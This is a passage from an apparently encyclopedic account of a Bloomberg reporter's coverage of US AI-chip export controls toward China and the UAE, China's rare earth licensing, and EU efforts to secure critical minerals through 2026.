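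According to the story, any new rules could take months. In April, the Commerce Department confirmed that it was requiring licences for the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China, and a comparable AMD product (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025). About three months later, in July, the administration told Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). By December 2025, it was prepared to let selected Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, but not Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell (Reynolds and Modrich, *AI Chips, Global Supply Chains and Tech Policy*, 2025).

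The diffusion rule lasted four months. Hawkins and colleagues had reported that the White House wanted to "streamline and strengthen" it. The rule let chipmakers send up to about 1,700 GPUs to most countries by notifying the government, and some officials wanted to lower that limit so that more orders would need a licence. But on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A year later the administration was apparently moving back towards tighter controls. It had drafted rules requiring US approval for every AI chip export, according to a 2026 TechCrunch report summarised in daily.dev's *US reportedly considering sweeping new chip export controls*.

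### Nvidia chips for the UAE

On the day of the rescission, Trump began a tour of the Middle East. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) that the US might let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of the most advanced AI chips each year through 2027. American companies building data centres there would get four fifths of the chips, and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 would get the rest. The US had required licences for such sales since 2023 because it feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries.

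A fifth of 500,000 chips a year would give G42 about 300,000 by the end of 2027, yet the story puts its total at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. Both figures can be right if each chip does the work of three to five H100s, as newer models might. The story obscures this by calling the H100 Nvidia's best current product, when the company was already selling Blackwell chips. The sources estimated that G42's share was about four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed it.

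All the numbers came from unnamed people, who stressed that the terms could still change. Reuters' own sources gave the same annual total and share for G42, and Freifeld added in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the agreement might run until 2030. The White House didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg, and Nvidia, G42, OpenAI and the UAE embassy declined to comment.

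The disagreement in Washington was mostly about how fast China was catching up. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, who was central to the talks, wrote on X that the US was "no longer the only game in town" and should sign up partners quickly. John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House China committee, wanted "verifiable guardrails" first. During Biden's presidency, G42 had promised to drop Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, but some Pentagon officials doubted it would fully cut ties with China. Even if no chips left the UAE, Chinese companies might rent computing power there over the internet, and the story said it was unclear whether the US would forbid this.

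The US and the UAE reached an agreement that month, but exports followed slowly. The first licences, for several billion dollars' worth of chips, went to American customers, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (October 2025). In November the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 with the computing power of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), on condition that G42 met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The 35,000 figure is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the May draft.

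In May 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close a possible loophole for chip exports to Chinese firms outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). In December 2026 the US still restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

### Co-authors and stated views

Leonard wrote most of these stories with colleagues. Fortune lists 45 Bloomberg articles under her name from March 2019 to June 2025. Nine of them, including the three on Huawei from 2019, are about US export controls on technology, and all nine have at least one named co-author. The nine do not include articles on the chip shortage, subsidies for American factories or China's ban on the US memory maker Micron.

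MacKenzie Hawkins shares four of the nine bylines, all between September 2024 and May 2025. Ian King shares three, from November 2019, December 2021 and July 2023. Koc, Ben Bartenstein, Takashi Mochizuki, Dina Bass, Nick Wadhams and Margaret Talev appear once each. The list is only Fortune's selection, so it can't show how often Leonard worked with anyone. For example, it omits the January 2023 story on the Dutch and Japanese agreement, which would give Koc a second shared byline.

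No interview or post in which Leonard gives her own opinion of AI or chip policy had surfaced by December 2026.

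## Reporting from Germany on rare earths and economic security

Rare earths are a group of 17 metallic elements, used most importantly in the permanent magnets of electric motors, wind turbines and guided missiles. Yu (2026), writing in Chinese on the news site ifeng, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the main type of permanent magnet. In 2005 it made about half of those magnets. A new mine in Europe would not end dependence on China, because the ore would still need refining.

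### How the licences give China leverage

Since April 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce has required export licences for seven rare earths, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. Exporters need approval for each shipment. Licences let officials keep most customers' factories running, refuse weapons makers and slow approvals when talks go badly, without announcing a new measure. A ban would have ended all of China's sales and sent every customer looking for another supplier. In May 2025 the US and China agreed on a 90-day tariff truce that was supposed to restore supplies. China delayed the licences without formally withdrawing from the truce, and American manufacturers began to shut down operations.

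According to the Atlantic Council's *Europe's rare earth strategy is betting on allies*, the applications also show China what individual companies and countries need, information that few other governments have.

In October 2025 the ministry extended the licensing to processing technology and to products with even traces of Chinese rare earths, as Bermingham reported in the South China Morning Post. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April ones. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's unsigned blog post *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026).

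### German companies' secrets

Leonard described the information the forms require in Bloomberg's *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* (25 October 2025). People who had seen the forms said applicants must provide manufacturing diagrams, customer details and photos showing where the minerals are in a product. Some must also give production figures for the past three years and projections for the next three. The licence lasts six months. ThePrint republished the article as *For rare earth trade, German firms are handing over secrets*, crediting Arne Delfs and Kamil Kowalcze with assistance.

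Chinese officials could use the data to find out which German companies have low stocks or only one supplier. The story gives no example of officials using a company's data against it. But they had signalled that if a buyer ordered more than it needed for production, they would suspect it of smuggling, either for military purposes or to the US. To judge that, they must know how much each factory uses. Large German manufacturers were getting enough to keep production running but had almost given up on emergency stockpiles.

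The German government knew less about these companies than China did. According to unnamed officials, the economy ministry sent out questionnaires that nobody answered, then called in business leaders and learned little. The German embassy in Beijing had given China a list of priority cases. The list helped bigger companies get licences, but it left out smaller ones without lobbyists and showed China where Germany was most vulnerable. Unnamed people also said that the industry federation BDI had written to the economy minister asking for an urgent meeting and never heard back. A ministry spokeswoman, Luisa-Maria Spoo, said the ministry was in "close and regular contact" with the BDI, which leaves open whether anyone answered the letter.

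Leonard's figures on delays come from a September survey of 22 companies by the European Chamber of Commerce in China. China had approved only 19 of their 141 applications, and the companies expected 46 production shutdowns that month. The Atlantic Council puts the approval rate for European requests higher, at a quarter. EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that China had "properly addressed" about half of 2,000 applications, according to The Spokesman-Review, but that could include refusals. These figures may also cover different periods. The chamber's sample was small, and companies in trouble may have been more likely to answer.

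Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a think tank that studies China, told Leonard that the data could also show China how NATO countries' defence industries depend on each other. MERICS estimates that Germany gets 95% of its rare earths from China, far more than any other EU country. China's Commerce Ministry has said the rules help "better defend world peace". Beijing had offered to relax some of the rules if Germany loosened its own limits on high-tech exports, according to people familiar with the talks.

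### No quick way out for Brussels or Washington

The October story mentioned that the European Commission was preparing options for retaliation. But two weeks later, Bloomberg's *EU Warns It Lacks Near-Term Power to Sway China on Rare Earths* (2025), which also carries Leonard's byline, reported that senior EU officials had privately told member states that the EU could do little in the near term to make China ease the controls, and that its economic security plans had so far fallen short. Six months later, a European diplomat conceded that "we have little leverage here", according to Bermingham in *In a bind over rare earths, Europe watches US-China tussle*. By July 2026, German officials were looking for Chinese weaknesses that the EU could exploit in a trade war, according to Semafor's *Germany wants to know China's trade vulnerabilities* (2026).

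The US had more to bargain with, and after the October summit the White House announced that China had agreed to the "de facto removal" of various curbs. On 14 November, Leonard (2025) reported in *China and US yet to agree rare earth deal weeks after talks* that the two countries were still negotiating what this meant. Leonard's one unnamed source said they had until the end of the month to agree on terms for "general licenses".

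Under Chinese law, a general licence covers several shipments to one or more approved buyers for up to three years. Officials still vet the buyers, who should already have a good record of single-shipment approvals. The licences would save time but leave China free to refuse. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China could also withdraw them whenever it wanted to exert pressure. The US had already cut tariffs and paused some national security measures, while China had not publicly confirmed the licensing promise. Neither government immediately responded to Leonard's questions.

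Leonard's source was right that the announced deal was unfinished, and the November deadline passed without an agreement. In *US rare earth buyers still see China curbs despite Trump deal*, Deaux (2025) reported in late December that China was sending the US more finished magnets but withholding the materials that American companies needed to make their own. Meanwhile, European companies had begun to get longer licences. After Trump and Xi met again in May 2026, the White House dropped its earlier claim that China would "effectively eliminate" the controls, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*.

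### American buyers in Europe

Because China refuses to supply weapons makers, Western defence companies compete for rare earths that left China before April 2025. Alviž and Leonard reported in *US firms are snapping up the rare earths that Europe needs* on 2 December 2025 that the Americans were winning. Tim Borgschulte, chief financial officer of the Berlin trader Noble Elements, said it took three to four weeks to sell a tonne of terbium, a rare earth, to a European customer, but three to four days to sell it to an American one. His European defence customers often didn't know how much they needed, in what quality or by when.

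Jan Giese, a senior manager at the Frankfurt metals trader Tradium, said US defence companies buy the material and pass it to the suppliers that make their components. This gives the suppliers what they need, attracts less scrutiny, and hides part of the supply chain if China tightens its rules further. He said European defence companies try to buy for themselves without coordinating with their suppliers. A person at a German defence company said the Americans had left it only small amounts at high prices. Another unnamed source, at a European defence company, said shortages could affect production within months.

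Borgschulte and Giese know the market well, but they sell rare earths and benefit when customers hurry to buy. The story quotes no American buyer and has no figures for how much American companies bought. The reporters acknowledged that stocks change hands too quickly to measure easily.

Comments from European industry were calmer. Armin Papperger, chief executive of Rheinmetall, Germany's biggest arms maker, had said on an earnings call in early November that the company ran weekly stress tests on its raw materials. "We have billions in our stock at the moment," he said, though this included components as well as critical materials. Rheinmetall's car parts business was having more trouble than its larger defence business because it needed more rare earths. Smaller companies often can't afford to stockpile, and if they do, they risk being left with expensive material they don't need.

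Hans Christoph Atzpodien, chairman of the German defence industry association, disputed that European companies were unprepared. He said the main obstacle was processing, which Germany had been "happy to outsource" to China. Processing produces hazardous by-products, so permits are hard to get, and many European countries lack the technology. Borgschulte said some French companies had persuaded retired workers to come back and rebuild the lost expertise.

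Governments had also responded differently. The US had bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only American rare earths mine, and guaranteed it minimum prices for ten years. Germany's development bank had a €1 billion raw materials fund, and the EU was about to present a new plan, RESourceEU. But the EU did not restrict where traders could sell rare earths stored in Europe, so the Americans could buy them and ship them out. Thorsten Benner, who directs a Berlin policy institute, called for a "whatever it takes" effort like the one in the euro crisis.

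### The Bruegel roundtable

The day before that story appeared, Leonard was due to speak at a Bruegel roundtable on economic security. Bruegel's *Mapping the new EU economic security framework* lists her as one of three speakers for the session on the EU's forthcoming economic security doctrine, along with Henrik Adam, president of the steel industry association Eurofer, and Peter Sandler, the European Commission's director for economic security. The session dealt with the EU's tools for protecting and promoting its economy, such as export controls, investment screening and industrial subsidies. A separate session on critical raw materials had other speakers.

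Bruegel organised the meeting with the German Institute for International and Security Affairs and Atlantik-Brücke, a German association for transatlantic relations. The meeting was closed to the public, and no record of Leonard's remarks has surfaced.

### The partnership with the United States

*EU offering US partnership in critical minerals to check China*, by Nardelli and Leonard, appeared on 3 February 2026, the day before the US hosted ministers from dozens of countries to discuss critical minerals. It cited unnamed sources who said the EU was ready to sign a memorandum promising a "Strategic Partnership Roadmap" within three months. The draft proposed joint projects, price support and possibly shared responses to shortages. The EU and the US would also exempt each other from export restrictions on critical raw materials.

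In one clause, the EU proposed that both sides respect each other's territorial integrity, weeks after Trump had signalled plans to buy Greenland from Denmark. The US had been pressing individual EU countries to sign their own deals, and the Commission had asked them to stick together. The Commission called the talks "vital" but did not comment on the proposal. Officials doubted that the two sides could quickly agree on anything substantial.

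The next day, the European Commission, the United States and Japan promised in *Advancing Economic Security* (2026) a memorandum within 30 days. Šefčovič and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed one on 24 April, De Ruiter (2026) reported for Euronews. That was about seven weeks after the deadline, so the officials' doubts about speed were justified.

*US, EU deepen cooperation on critical minerals with eye to broader agreement* (Shalal and Lewis, 2026) reports that Greer announced a separate action plan on trade the same day. The plan's main idea is a price floor, or guaranteed minimum price, that would stop cheap Chinese exports from driving Western producers out of business. But it only commits the two sides to discussing price floors, stockpiling and other measures. Šefčovič said "the real test will be the execution" and hoped to start pilot projects by the end of 2026.

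### A mine in Slovakia

Leonard wrote again about Europe's slow progress in a newsletter item signed from Frankfurt, *EU Seeks to Overcome Complacency in Global Race for Rare Earths* (2026). An archived copy is dated Tuesday 12 May 2026, which fits the item's mention of an upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi that Thursday. No later byline by Leonard had been found by December 2026.

The item is based on Leonard and Megson's *Race for critical minerals leaves EU struggling to keep up* (2026), a longer article about an abandoned mine near Bratislava. The mine contains antimony, which is not a rare earth, despite the newsletter's headline. Armies need antimony for munitions and night-vision goggles, and China controls almost 80% of its processing. The mine's Canadian owner, Military Metals, said it could meet up to a third of Europe's demand within two or three years. But the company was worth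 less than $30 million and had no European buyer under contract. An American company had already asked to see the site.

Leonard and Megson saw the main problem as a lack of money and political will. Germany's raw materials fund had supported only two projects, and its ministries could not agree on a strategy. Frank Hartmann, the German foreign ministry's official for Asia, had said publicly that Europe was too slow and working on a "too limited scale". According to Yu, the EU's strategic minerals projects need more than €43 billion, but its fund for them holds €3 billion.

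European officials also feared that Trump would make a deal with Xi that favoured American companies. The summit ended with no rare earth deal confirmed, according to *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed* (2026). The White House later said China would address American shortages of several rare earths, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence reported.

On 28 May Slovakia's environment ministry revoked the mine's exploration licence, according to Mugglehead's *Military Metals drops 60% after Slovakian antimony mine license revoked*. More EU money would not have helped the mine without that licence. The company said it would take legal action.
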